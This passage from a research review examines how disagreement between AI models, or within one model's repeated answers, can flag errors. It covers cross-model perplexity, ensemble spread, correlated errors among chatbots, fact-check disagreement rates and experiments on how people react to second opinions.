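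Better grouping cannot reveal an error that a model repeats every time. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC of only 0.58 for semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. In Ding's main experiment, 53 graduate students put hard science and mathematics questions to OpenAI models 50 times each. On the science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and 48% of those answers were wrong. GPT-4.1 is no longer a leading model, but the result shows that a model can answer consistently and still often be wrong. GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent and slightly more accurate.

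### When a second model reads the answer

*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, published in March 2026, describes how a second model can help detect such errors without writing its own answer. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assign a probability to every possible next token. One model answers the question. Another model, the reader, then processes the question and answer together, and a program records the probability that the reader assigned to each token of the answer.

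Cross-model perplexity measures how improbable the answer was to the reader, which researchers call its surprise. If the answer has T tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_T:

cross-model perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_T) / T)

A two-token answer has a perplexity of about 1.2 if its tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, and 10 if they have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.02. In the paper's example, Llama-3-8B gives 1942 as the year the United States entered the Second World War. The reader, Qwen2.5-7B, assigns "1942" a low probability, so the perplexity is high and the answer is worth checking.

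Cross-model entropy uses the reader's probabilities for every possible token at each position, not only the token that appears in the answer. The program calculates the entropy at each position and averages the results. If the reader assigns nearly all its probability to 1941, an answer of 1942 produces high perplexity but low entropy. If the reader spreads its probability over many years, the entropy is high whichever year the answer gives, which suggests that the reader is also uncertain.

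Gorbett and Jana tested their method on seven models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and OLMo families. The models had at most 8 billion parameters, which makes them far smaller than today's leading chatbots. The questions came from MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects), TriviaQA (trivia, with or without a passage to consult) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems).

The reading model helped most on MMLU, where cross-model perplexity had an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the answering model's own entropy. With OLMo-7B answering and Llama-3-8B reading, perplexity was about nine times as high when only OLMo was wrong as in the other cases, while OLMo's own entropy hardly changed. The advantage was smaller on GSM8K, at 0.62 to 0.58. On TriviaQA with a passage, cross-model entropy scored 0.74 and the model's own entropy 0.73. Without a passage, the model's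 own entropy did better, scoring 0.78 compared with 0.75 for cross-model perplexity.

The paper also compares the two measures with methods that require models to write more answers. The table gives average AUROC for pairs of models whose accuracy differed by more than five percentage points.

| Signal | MMLU | TriviaQA, with passage | TriviaQA, no passage | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-model perplexity | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
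| Cross-model entropy | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Whether the second model gives the same answer | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Semantic entropy of ten answers from one model | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.73 |

Comparing the two models' answers, as a chatbot user would, beat both cross-model measures on every test. But the second model was always the more accurate one, which made disagreement a better sign that the first was wrong. On GSM8K, for example, one of the second models, Qwen2.5-7B, was right 90% of the time, so when it disagreed with a weaker model, the weaker model was usually wrong. Comparing answers would probably work less well for a user with two equally good chatbots.

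Cross-model perplexity is attractive mainly because reading an answer takes much less computing than writing one. It is more useful to developers than to the tenant because it requires the reading model's token probabilities, which commercial providers do not always supply, as McCabe and colleagues note. It also fails when the reading model has the same gaps in its knowledge as the answering model. When Qwen2.5-7B read Mistral-7B's TriviaQA answers, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.42, which is worse than guessing, compared with 0.85 for Mistral's own entropy. Unusual wording can also raise the perplexity of a correct answer.

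Where probabilities are available, they give more information than a yes-or-no comparison, because two models can choose the same answer even though one of them came close to choosing another. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) compares a small model with a more heavily compressed copy of itself. The probability that the copy gave to the original answer was a better sign of error than whether the copy changed the answer.

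### Combining self-consistency with a second opinion

A model's disagreement with itself and its disagreement with other models reveal partly different errors, so several researchers have combined them. Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Verify when Uncertain*, first estimated how much anyone could learn from one model's repeated answers. They trained a neural network to predict errors from the pattern of agreement among those answers, and found that existing scores already did nearly as well. Adding answers from a second model improved the predictions, even when the second model was weaker. A simple weighted average worked almost as well as the trained network:

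combined score = (1 − λ) × self-disagreement + λ × cross-model disagreement

Here λ is a weight between 0 and 1. When the second model is weaker than the first, a middling weight works best.

Hamidieh and colleagues use the gap between a chatbot's disagreement with other chatbots and its disagreement with itself. Suppose one chatbot answers "two months" every time, so its self-disagreement is 0. Of four other chatbots, three always answer "four months" and one always answers "two months". The first chatbot's answers conflict with 75% of theirs, so the gap is 0.75. The total uncertainty is the gap plus the self-disagreement, which equals the average disagreement between the first chatbot's answers and those of the others.

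Hamidieh and colleagues compared ten answers from one model with ten from five models, two from each, to keep the comparison fair. The mixed set had a higher average AUROC on all ten tasks, by up to 0.15. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the mixed set raised AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is still not far above chance (0.5). Disagreement between models was a poor guide to errors in tasks such as summarising, where many different answers are acceptable.

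The two papers differ on when a second model is worth consulting. To save computing, Xue and colleagues propose accepting an answer if the model repeats it very consistently, rejecting it if the model is very inconsistent, and consulting a second model only in between. But Hamidieh and colleagues found that other models were most informative when the first model was most consistent, which is one of the cases where Xue and colleagues would not consult them. The savings were also modest, because keeping 95% of the benefit of a strong second model still required consulting it on 72% to 87% of questions, depending on the question set. The tenant has only one question, so she can easily get a second opinion, and she should do so even if her first chatbot gives the same answer every time.

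### The spread of a trained ensemble

Before chatbots became common, researchers mostly measured disagreement between networks they had trained themselves. In a deep ensemble, a method from the 2010s, researchers train the same kind of network several times on the same data. The runs differ only in their random starting points and the order of the data. Each network gives a probability for every possible outcome, and the ensemble's forecast is the average of these probabilities across the networks.

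This design separates two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited knowledge, and more training data can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty is noise in the case itself, such as the result of a coin toss, and remains however much a model learns. McAfee and Barnes (2025), in *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?*, measure them as follows:

epistemic uncertainty = variance of the networks' probabilities for each outcome, added up over the outcomes

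aleatoric uncertainty = average entropy of the individual networks' forecasts

Suppose two networks forecast whether a river will flood. If both give a 50% chance, the variance is 0 because the forecasts match, and the average entropy is 1 bit, the maximum for two outcomes, because each forecast is a toss-up. If one gives 95% and the other 5%, their average forecast is still 50%, but the variance is 0.41 and the average entropy is only 0.29 bits. Each forecast is now nearly certain, but the two conflict, so at least one network has learned something wrong.

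McAfee and Barnes trained ensembles of 100 networks to forecast El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, in simulated climates. As the simulated climate warmed and moved away from the conditions in the training data, the forecasts got worse and the networks disagreed more, while the average entropy of their individual forecasts became a less reliable guide to uncertainty. Disagreement within an ensemble is therefore most useful as a warning that a case is unlike those the networks were trained on.

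The spread doesn't capture noise that all the networks account for in their predictions, or errors they have all learned. According to *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025), it captures the part of epistemic uncertainty that comes from randomness in training, but not the part that comes from having one sample of data rather than another, although this second part appeared to be smaller. Disagreement among chatbots can miss noise too. If the tenant asks five of them about her chances in court and all answer "about even", their disagreement is zero but the outcome is as uncertain as it could be.

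### Choosing a threshold

Someone still has to decide how much disagreement should trigger a check. A low threshold catches more errors but raises more false alarms. *Cross-model disagreement as a reference-free signal for prioritizing human review* illustrates this with 50 clips of medical speech transcribed by several systems. The study sorted the words by how strong the majority for each one was, then compared them with a human-corrected transcript. The error rate was 0.6% for words with strong majorities, 17.2% for medium majorities and 56.3% for weak ones.

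Strong majorities covered 71.5% of the words, medium ones 25.8% and weak ones 2.8%. In 10,000 words there would be about 644 errors, and two possible thresholds would give roughly these results:

| Words flagged for checking | Flagged | Errors caught | False alarms | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak majorities only | 280 | 158 | 122 | 486 |
| Weak and medium majorities | 2,860 | 601 | 2,259 | 43 |

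The lower threshold catches 93% of the errors instead of 25%, but a person has to check ten times as many words. AUROC doesn't show which threshold is better, because it summarizes performance over all possible thresholds. The choice depends on how much harm a missed error does. If a check always finds the error, it is worthwhile when the chance of an error multiplied by the harm of missing it outweighs the effort of checking. A missed error must therefore be about six times as bad as having to do a check for medium majorities, and about 170 times as bad for strong majorities. A wrong drug dose could easily be harmful enough to justify checking both. The tenant risks giving up her home too early and can read the government's guidance in a few minutes, so any disagreement is reason enough for her to check.

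A threshold can also determine whether a system answers. In *Beyond human gold standards*, several language models classify summaries of medical studies, and the system accepts a classification only if enough of them agree. The researchers varied the required number from three to seven. If five models must agree and only four do, the system leaves the question unanswered.

Developers can set a threshold by testing it on questions with known answers. Xue and colleagues used 400 such questions, and their thresholds worked nearly as well on different questions from the same source. The tenant has no test set for housing law, so she cannot tell what error rate a 3-1-1 split implies for her question.

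Even a rule that flags every conflict between answers misses shared errors. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) call these errors the blind spot of oversight based on disagreement.

*When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026) describes four AI systems that searched company filings for financial limits imposed by lenders. About 5% of the filings in which all four found no limit did contain one. By the study's estimate, all four missed the limit in one in eight of the filings that had one. No disagreement threshold would flag those filings, because all four systems gave the same answer.

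## How often current models disagree and how often they share an error

Leading chatbots often disagree about claims that people want checked. In *Beyond Benchmarks: Disagreement Among Frontier LLMs on Real-World Fact-Checks*, Jordanov, Yordanov and Jordanova (2026) tested five models on 1,000 recent claims that users had submitted to Lenz, a fact-checking service. The models were Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6-Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research. Each could search the web and had to choose one of five verdicts: true, mostly true, mixed, mostly false or false. On the claim that slavery is illegal in every country, Gemini's verdict was "true", Claude's and Grok's were "mostly true", and GPT's and Sonar's were "false".

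All five models gave a usable verdict on 997 claims. They were unanimous on only 365 of these.

| Split | Claims | Share | Fewest wrong verdicts possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 365 | 37% | 0 |
| One model dissents | 246 | 25% | 246 |
| Two models dissent | 274 | 27% | 548 |
| No majority | 112 | 11% | 336 |

The first version of the study, from May 2026, found a split on 672 of 1,000 claims (67%). It used older models, different claims and only four verdicts, so the fall to 63% does not mean that chatbots are starting to agree.

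Most people would compare two chatbots rather than five. In the later version, pairs of models gave the same verdict on 49% to 76% of claims, averaging 63%. A second chatbot would therefore have differed from the first, at least slightly, on a little more than a third of claims. The panel split on 65% of the legal claims, close to the overall rate, but there were only 62 of them.

### How many of the verdicts must be wrong

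If only one verdict per claim can be right, each split contains at least one error. At least 672 of the 5,000 verdicts in the first version and 632 of the 4,985 in the second are then wrong, or 13% in each. Counting every verdict outside the largest group as an error raises the minimum for the second version to 1,130 (last column of the table), or 23%.

That figure counts "true" and "mostly true" as a disagreement. On 400 of the 632 split claims, the verdicts were no more than one step apart, so the models could have read the evidence the same way but chosen different labels. Jordanov and colleagues call a disagreement substantive when two verdicts are at least two steps apart, which happened on 232 claims, or 23% of all claims.

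Two verdicts that are two steps apart can each be only one step from the right one, as "true" and "mixed" are when the right verdict is "mostly true". When verdicts are three or four steps apart, at least one must be off by more than one step, and the study found 109 claims with such a gap. At least 23% of the verdicts must be wrong if any miss counts as an error, but the minimum falls to 109 verdicts, or 2%, if one-step misses are allowed. Neither minimum includes errors that all five models shared.

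Other features of the study probably raised the disagreement rate. The models could not decline to answer, and people tend to send fact-checkers claims that are already in doubt. Each model judged each claim once, so some disagreements may come from random variation in a model's answers. Human fact-checkers also disagree about such labels. On another set of real claims, human annotators had an agreement score of 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

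Lenz also has a commercial interest in the result, since people who distrust a single chatbot are potential customers, and Jordanov is its chief executive. The company has published the claims, the verdicts and its code, so anyone can recount the splits. Its commercial interest is more likely to have affected the choice of claims and categories, which is a good reason to rely more on the 232 substantive disagreements than on the headline 63%.

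### What the models' confidence adds

The models also rated their confidence in each verdict from 1 to 10, and 76% of the ratings were 9 or 10. A user can learn little from one model's high rating about whether the others agree. Claims on which the models disagreed account for 3,160 verdicts, but only 1,193 verdicts in the whole study had a confidence of 8 or less. At least 1,967 of the 3,792 verdicts rated 9 or 10, more than half, were therefore on claims that split the models.

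The lowest of the five ratings was more informative. Substantive disagreements occurred on 54% of claims when at least one model gave a 6 or less, but on only 3% when every model gave a 9 or 10. Part of this pattern comes from the labels. The models gave a 9 or 10 to 92% of their "true" verdicts but to only 49% of their "mostly true" ones, and they also disagreed most over the middle verdicts.

A low rating is a reason to check, but the same number can mean different things from different models. Claude's average rating was 8.2 and Gemini's was 9.5. An 8 was ordinary for Claude, but Gemini gave an 8 to only 13 claims. Someone with ratings from five chatbots can avoid this problem by comparing their verdicts directly. The study has no answer key, so it cannot show whether the models were right when they were confident and unanimous.

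### Questions with an answer key

Multiple-choice tests avoid the problem of neighbouring verdicts. *Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) compared models' answers to 12,032 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test covering 14 subjects, and 448 expert-level science questions from GPQA. Pairs of models that both scored above 60% disagreed on 16% to 38% of the MMLU-Pro questions and 17% to 32% of the GPQA questions. Models with similar scores often got different questions right. The newest models should disagree less on these tests, because two models that each score 90% can disagree on at most 20% of the questions.

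The right answer can also lie outside the range of the models' answers. Yang and Wang had eight models re-score pupils' essays from a trial of a literacy programme. The programme's estimated effect ranged from 0.19 to 0.35, depending on the model, but the human graders' original scores gave 0.44. If the human graders were right, all eight models erred in the same direction. In that case, a researcher who compared the models would have seen that they disagreed seriously, but would still have looked for the effect in the wrong range.

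### Choosing the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often pairs of models choose the same wrong answer on questions that both get wrong. With four options, two models picking at random among the three wrong answers would match a third of the time.

Across 71 models answering 14,042 four-option questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. In a second set, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Comparing two models' answers in the first set would therefore have exposed only 40% of the errors they made on the same questions.

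Models can give the same wrong answer more often than chance without having learned the mistake from the same data, since a tempting wrong option can mislead independent models too. Either way, comparing their answers won't reveal the error to the user. Some matches do suggest a hidden connection, however. A Google model and one from the company Writer were both wrong on about 22% of the four-option questions, and gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two.

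Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure that takes account of accuracy. Two very accurate models will agree often simply because both are right, so the measure subtracts the agreement expected from independent models with the same accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

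The expected agreement is the chance that both models are right plus the chance that both pick the same wrong option at random. For two models with 80% accuracy on four-option questions, it is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or about 0.65. If they actually agree on 80% of the questions, their similarity is 0.42. Two models with 50% accuracy have an expected agreement of only 0.33, so the same 80% agreement would give them a similarity of 0.70. The full version also uses the probability each model gives to every option, which distinguishes a near tie from a firm choice.

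### Do stronger models share more errors?

Both studies found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Similarity rose with accuracy on both tests they used. In Kim and colleagues' data on four-option questions, when two models of average accuracy from different companies were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Kim and colleagues' regression estimate is about 74% for two models that are each one standard deviation above average in accuracy.

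One possible explanation is that strong models fail only on hard questions, where any model would tend to pick the same wrong option. But Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions, so difficulty does not seem to explain much of the trend. Mistakes in the answer key could also contribute because, as Gorbett and colleagues point out, two models that answer correctly will both be marked wrong if the key is wrong.

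One pair of models can share a larger proportion of its errors than another pair and still have fewer shared errors. Suppose two models each get 30% of questions wrong and share half of those errors. Their disagreement exposes the other half, and they share an error on 15% of all questions. Two better models might each get only 10% wrong but share 80% of their errors. Disagreement would then expose only a fifth of each model's errors, but they would share an error on only 8% of questions. A user is better off with the second pair, although comparing their answers helps her less.

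There is less evidence on the newest models. In an exploratory check, Ding found that the GPT-4.1 models shared wrong answers with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 more often than expected by chance, but did not find this for the more capable Claude Opus 4.7. A large gap in ability may explain the difference, since a much stronger model shares fewer errors with a weak one.

### How many errors no disagreement flags

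Gorbett and colleagues measured the share of errors that a second model exposes. They had 15 open models, with between 1.7 billion and 405 billion parameters, judge whether claims were true, and looked at the false claims that the more accurate model of each pair accepted:

share exposed = 1 − (rate at which both accept a false claim) / (rate at which the better model does)

They read the models' judgements partly with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to detect from a model's internal activity whether it treats a claim as true. With these probes, disagreement revealed an average of 39% or 43% of the better model's errors, depending on the type of probe.

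The models' plain yes-or-no answers were a worse guide. On three of the four data sets in one comparison, disagreement between the models typically exposed 16% or less of the better model's errors. The models answered yes too often, so they accepted many of the same false claims. They also answered without reasoning first, and chatbots that reason first may do better.

Agreement was much more trustworthy on some subjects than on others. When the claims were simple statements, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two", fewer than 3% of those that a typical pair of models accepted were false, after a correction for the models' tendency to say yes. On the other three data sets, 8% to 37% were false.

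A larger panel catches more errors but raises many more false alarms. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models had to decide whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and the right answer was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli's totals imply the following results:

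| | Majority of models right | Majority of models wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All nine agree | 290 | 29 |
| At least one dissents | 430 | 251 |

The models disagreed on 251 of the 280 items the panel got wrong, or 90%. But they also disagreed on 430 items it got right, so 63% of the disagreements were false alarms. When the models were unanimous, they were right 91% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time when unanimous. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, which probably increased both the errors and the false alarms.

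All nine models were wrong on 51 items. They gave the same wrong answer on 29 of these and different wrong answers on the other 22, so disagreement flagged only those 22.

Kohli also estimated how many independent judges the panel was worth:

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. The correlation is 0 if two judges err together only as often as chance predicts, and 1 if they always err together. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 are worth about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more judges could never raise that above 2.6. Differences in difficulty between items explained little of the panel's shortfall.

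Very large panels of models almost never agree unanimously on a wrong answer when there are many options. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 MMLU-Pro questions that all 37 of its models got wrong. All 37 chose the same wrong answer on only one of these questions, and 36 did so on six more. A rule that flags any disagreement would therefore catch 159 of the 160, although few people will query that many models.

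Models are more likely to all fail together on open questions, which are what people usually ask. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested up to 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Every model failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5%. Estimates based on correlations between pairs of models predicted only about 2%, so even a careful comparison of pairs can understate how often all the models fail together.

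Chen then put the same GPQA questions to models with and without the answer options. With the options, at least one model got each question right. Without them, every model failed on 10 of 79, or 13%. Options let a model reach the right answer by luck or elimination, so multiple-choice tests can make a panel look safer than it is. However, these figures count any wrong answer. Models that all get an open question wrong may still give different answers, and that disagreement would warn the user.

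### One developer or several

Models from the same developer can contradict each other. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked chatbots about AI-generated images of the Earth after publishing an article that debunked them. One Gemini model correctly answered that the images weren't real, but two others were still wrong. On average, though, models from the same developer or model family make more similar errors than unrelated models.

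| Study and measure | Same developer or family | Different ones |
|---|---|---|
| Chen: error correlation, mixed questions | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen: error correlation, MMLU-Pro | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Gorbett and colleagues: error correlation, first type of probe | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Gorbett and colleagues: false claims both accept, first type of probe | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Gorbett and colleagues: false claims both accept, second type of probe | 8.4% | 8.9% |

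Choosing models from different families clearly lowered the correlation in Gorbett and colleagues' data, but hardly changed how often both models accepted a false claim. Their formula for two models with error rates p₁ and p₂ and error correlation ρ helps to explain why:

shared error rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both will accept 9.8% of false claims. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but lowering each model's error rate to 15% reduces it to 6.8%. A second chatbot from another company is therefore a worse choice than another model from the first company if it is noticeably less accurate.

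Kim and colleagues' results also suggest that the developer's name is at best a rough guide to whether two models will share an error. Two models from the same company were 7 percentage points more likely to choose the same wrong answer on one set of questions, but only 2 points more likely on the other. In Gorbett and colleagues' data, the rate at which two models accepted the same false claim ranged from 0.5% to 29%, a spread much larger than the difference between same-family and mixed pairs. In the later Lenz study, the two models that agreed most often were Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, which gave the same verdict on 76% of claims.

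## Adding a second opinion to an AI recommendation

Disagreement between two answers helps a user only if she reacts to it more when the first answer is wrong than when it is right. Lu and colleagues tested whether people do this in three experiments with 1,280 participants. They added second opinions to an AI model's verdicts on film reviews.

### A second opinion on every question

All three experiments used the same 20 reviews, each 280 to 300 words long, and the same AI model, which was right on 15 of them. To collect second opinions, the researchers asked 34 online workers to judge the reviews without seeing the AI's verdicts. They then picked three workers who agreed with the AI most often (on 77% of the reviews), three who agreed on half, and three who agreed least often (on 30%).

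The 428 participants in the first experiment came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. A control group saw only the AI's verdict on each review. The other three groups also saw a verdict from a peer, a fellow worker whom the program drew at random from the high-, medium- or low-agreement trio. Participants judged each review positive or negative and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. Anyone who got more than 65% right earned a bonus of five cents for each right answer.

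Second opinions reduced over-reliance in all three groups, with effect sizes (d) ranging from 0.26 with high-agreement peers to 0.44 with low-agreement peers. This measure is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, and by convention 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. But second opinions also increased under-reliance, with effects of 0.14 to 0.22, and accuracy did not change significantly in any group.

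With high-agreement peers, over-reliance fell by about 12 percentage points and under-reliance rose by about 6. Because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, the average participant lost more right answers than they gained. Over the 20 reviews, they gained 0.6 where the AI was wrong and lost 0.9 where it was right. At these rates, a second opinion would improve accuracy only if the AI was wrong on more than about 34% of the reviews. If the AI was right 95% of the time, the same changes in behaviour would lower accuracy by about five percentage points. Lu and colleagues suggest that constant second opinions are more likely to do harm when the AI is more accurate.

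Participants took longer over each review when they saw medium- or low-agreement peers (d = 0.17 and 0.15), but not when they saw high-agreement peers. Those with low-agreement peers were also more confident in their correct answers than the control group was. Confidence in wrong answers did not differ significantly between any two groups, so frequent disagreement doesn't seem to have made people doubt their wrong answers.

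Half of these participants finished the task within 176 seconds. Reading all 20 reviews in that time would require a speed of about 2,000 words a minute, so most participants must have skimmed the reviews or relied on the verdicts. The results therefore show how people handle conflicting advice when they put little effort into a question, and a tenant who might lose her home would presumably try harder. The main statistical tests also treat each person's 20 decisions as independent, which makes the effects look more certain than they are. A further analysis that allowed for differences between people and between reviews found effects in the same direction.

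### Why accuracy did not improve

The participants saw many false alarms, where a peer disagreed with the AI although it was right. When the AI was right, high-agreement peers agreed with it 82% of the time, medium-agreement peers 51% and low-agreement peers 31%. When it was wrong, the figures were 60%, 47% and 27%. The table converts these rates into average counts for the 15 reviews the AI got right and the 5 it got wrong.

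| Peers | AI right, peer disagrees (false alarm) | AI wrong, peer disagrees | AI wrong, peer agrees | False alarms as a share of disagreements | Peer's own score (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High agreement | 2.7 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 57% | 14.3 |
| Medium agreement | 7.3 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 73% | 10.3 |
| Low agreement | 10.3 | 3.7 | 1.3 | 74% | 8.3 |

Before seeing a second opinion, participants should have estimated a 25% chance that the AI was wrong. When a high-agreement peer disagreed with the AI, that chance rose to 43%. When a medium- or low-agreement peer disagreed, it rose only to 27% or 26%, so the disagreement was almost no evidence of an AI error. The low-agreement peers were less accurate than a coin toss, yet they reduced reliance on the AI the most. In every group, when the AI and the peer disagreed, the AI was more likely to be right.

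Participants reacted to false alarms almost as strongly as to justified warnings. For a typical participant and review, Lu and colleagues' estimates imply that a conflict between the AI and a high-agreement peer lowered the chance of following the AI from 87% to 67% when the AI was right, and from 79% to 55% when it was wrong. When the peer agreed with the AI, participants did not follow the AI more than the control group did. When the peer repeated the AI's mistake, they followed the AI about 71% of the time, less often than the control group, which suggests that the conflicts on other reviews had made them warier in general.

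This result depends heavily on how good the second opinion is. If the peer had been right 95% of the time and its errors had been independent of the AI's, the peer would have contradicted, on average, 4.75 of the AI's 5 errors and only 0.75 of the AI's 15 right answers. Participants who reacted to conflicts as they did in the experiment would have gained about one right answer each. The warning would then help even a user who could not tell which source was better.

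Lu and colleagues suggest giving people the reasons behind a second opinion, or the majority view of several advisers, so that they have more information than the disagreement alone. Reingold and colleagues, for example, found that showing an opposing model's explanation reduced over-reliance without significantly lowering accuracy.

### When the second opinion comes from another AI

The first experiment tested how people react when a person contradicts an AI, and they might react differently when two AI systems conflict. In the second experiment, Lu and colleagues told some of the 516 participants that the second opinion came from another worker, and others that it came from another AI model trained with a different algorithm. In each group, some participants saw high-agreement opinions and others saw low-agreement ones. A control group again saw only the first AI's verdicts.

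Under-reliance rose in all four groups that saw second opinions. Over-reliance fell significantly in all of them except the group that saw high-agreement opinions with the AI label. That group and the group that saw low-agreement opinions with the human label were significantly less accurate than the control group. The label itself had no significant effect on reliance or accuracy, so as far as this experiment could detect, people treat a conflict between two AI systems much as they treat one between an AI and a person. This makes the other two experiments more relevant to people who compare chatbots.

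But the verdicts attributed to a second AI were the same human workers' verdicts from the first experiment, with only the label changed. The similar results therefore show how people respond when they believe that two AI systems disagree, not how useful a real second model would be. A real model would make mistakes on different reviews than the workers did, and it might share more of the first model's errors.

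Frequent conflict also seemed to reduce trust in the first AI on reviews where the two opinions agreed. Among participants who saw low-agreement opinions with the AI label, a typical participant followed a correct verdict only about 55% of the time when the second opinion supported it, compared with 85% in the control group. One explanation Lu and colleagues offer is that people judge the first AI's accuracy by the overall level of agreement, and make little effort to work out whether it is right on each question.

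People do not always react to a visible conflict between AI assessments. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) asked 240 people to judge whether used cars were reasonably priced or overpriced. All of them saw GPT-5.1's verdict on each car, and half also saw two separate assessments by the same model, one based on photographs and the other on the car's specifications. The researchers chose the cars so that the overall verdict was right 75% of the time whether or not these assessments agreed.

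Seeing the two assessments agree made participants follow correct verdicts more often (80% of the time, up from 71%), but also wrong ones (75%, up from 62.5%). Seeing them disagree had almost no effect. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, disagreement reduced reliance and agreement did not increase it.

The difference may come from what the conflict was about. In the film-review experiments, a peer who disagreed contradicted the AI's recommendation itself. When the two car assessments conflicted, the overall verdict necessarily matched one of them, so two of the three verdicts on the screen still agreed. Participants may also have assumed that the AI had already weighed the conflict. A user with two chatbots has no overall verdict, so her position is closer to that of Lu and colleagues' participants.

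### Second opinions on request

One way to reduce false alarms is to let people ask for a second opinion only when they doubt the AI. In Lu and colleagues' third experiment, with 336 participants, two groups had a button that revealed a peer's verdict on the current review. The verdicts came from the high-agreement workers in one group and the low-agreement workers in the other. A control group had no button.

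Most participants never asked for a second opinion. In the high-agreement group, 31 people (34%) asked at least once, as did 44 (39%) in the low-agreement group. On average, those who asked had slightly less education and less knowledge of programming than those who didn't. Each group as a whole had higher under-reliance than the control group (d = 0.12 and 0.16), while over-reliance and accuracy did not change significantly.

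People were only slightly more likely to ask for a second opinion when the AI was wrong. In the high-agreement group, those who used the button did so on 51% of the reviews that the AI got wrong and 47% of those it got right. In the low-agreement group, the figures were 43% and 37%. If requests were unrelated to what the peer would say, a typical user of the button in the high-agreement group saw about 1.2 false alarms and 1.0 justified warnings over the 20 reviews, compared with 2.7 and 2.0 if every opinion had appeared automatically. The share of disagreements that were false alarms barely changed, at 55% instead of 57%.

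Lu and colleagues then compared the people who had asked for a second opinion with control participants of similar age, education, programming knowledge and score on a short reasoning test. In the high-agreement group, over-reliance was 47% among those who asked and 61% among their matches. Under-reliance did not rise significantly and, judging from the reported averages, was about 20% in both. Accuracy did not differ significantly, at 73% among those who asked and 69% among their matches. In the low-agreement group, over-reliance also fell, but under-reliance rose. Over-reliance therefore fell without a significant rise in under-reliance only among people who chose to ask and whose second opinions mostly agreed with the AI.

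Lu and colleagues suggest that asking for a second opinion helped because people asked more often when the AI was wrong, and because high-agreement peers seldom contradicted the AI when it was right. The first reason is weak because the difference in how often people asked was small. Self-selection is a plausible alternative. People who stop to click a button while most others are rushing may be more careful or already distrust the AI, so they might have rejected more of its wrong verdicts anyway. Matching cannot remove differences that the researchers did not measure, and the main result rests on only 31 pairs. The comparison between whole groups avoids self-selection because the researchers assigned people to groups at random, and it shows no clear benefit from the button.

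Whether people check a chatbot's answer seems to depend more on the person than on the answer. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six factual questions, each with a chatbot's answer, and used a browser extension to record which other sources they consulted. The chatbot was wrong on half of the questions. Some participants always checked its answers and others never did, and their existing trust in chatbots mattered more than the features of the answer. Consulting other AI systems predicted higher accuracy, while searching the web did not. This is encouraging for people who compare chatbots, but those who chose to consult a second AI may simply be better at finding answers.

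Some people with real legal problems already ask AI for second opinions. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026), a study of how Reddit users check legal advice from AI, found 15 posts (9.8%) that described comparing answers from several chatbots. One user described making the models "argue with each other" to expose errors and omissions.

Having to ask for advice doesn't necessarily make people more cautious about it. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked people about small visual details in films and offered AI advice that was usually wrong. Without AI, and with no money at stake, participants declined to answer about a third of the questions. With AI, they declined 2% when they had to request the advice and 1% when it appeared automatically. They requested it somewhat less often when wrong answers cost them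 money. The AI gave a first opinion rather than a second, but the study suggests that making advice optional does little to preserve people's willingness to withhold judgement.

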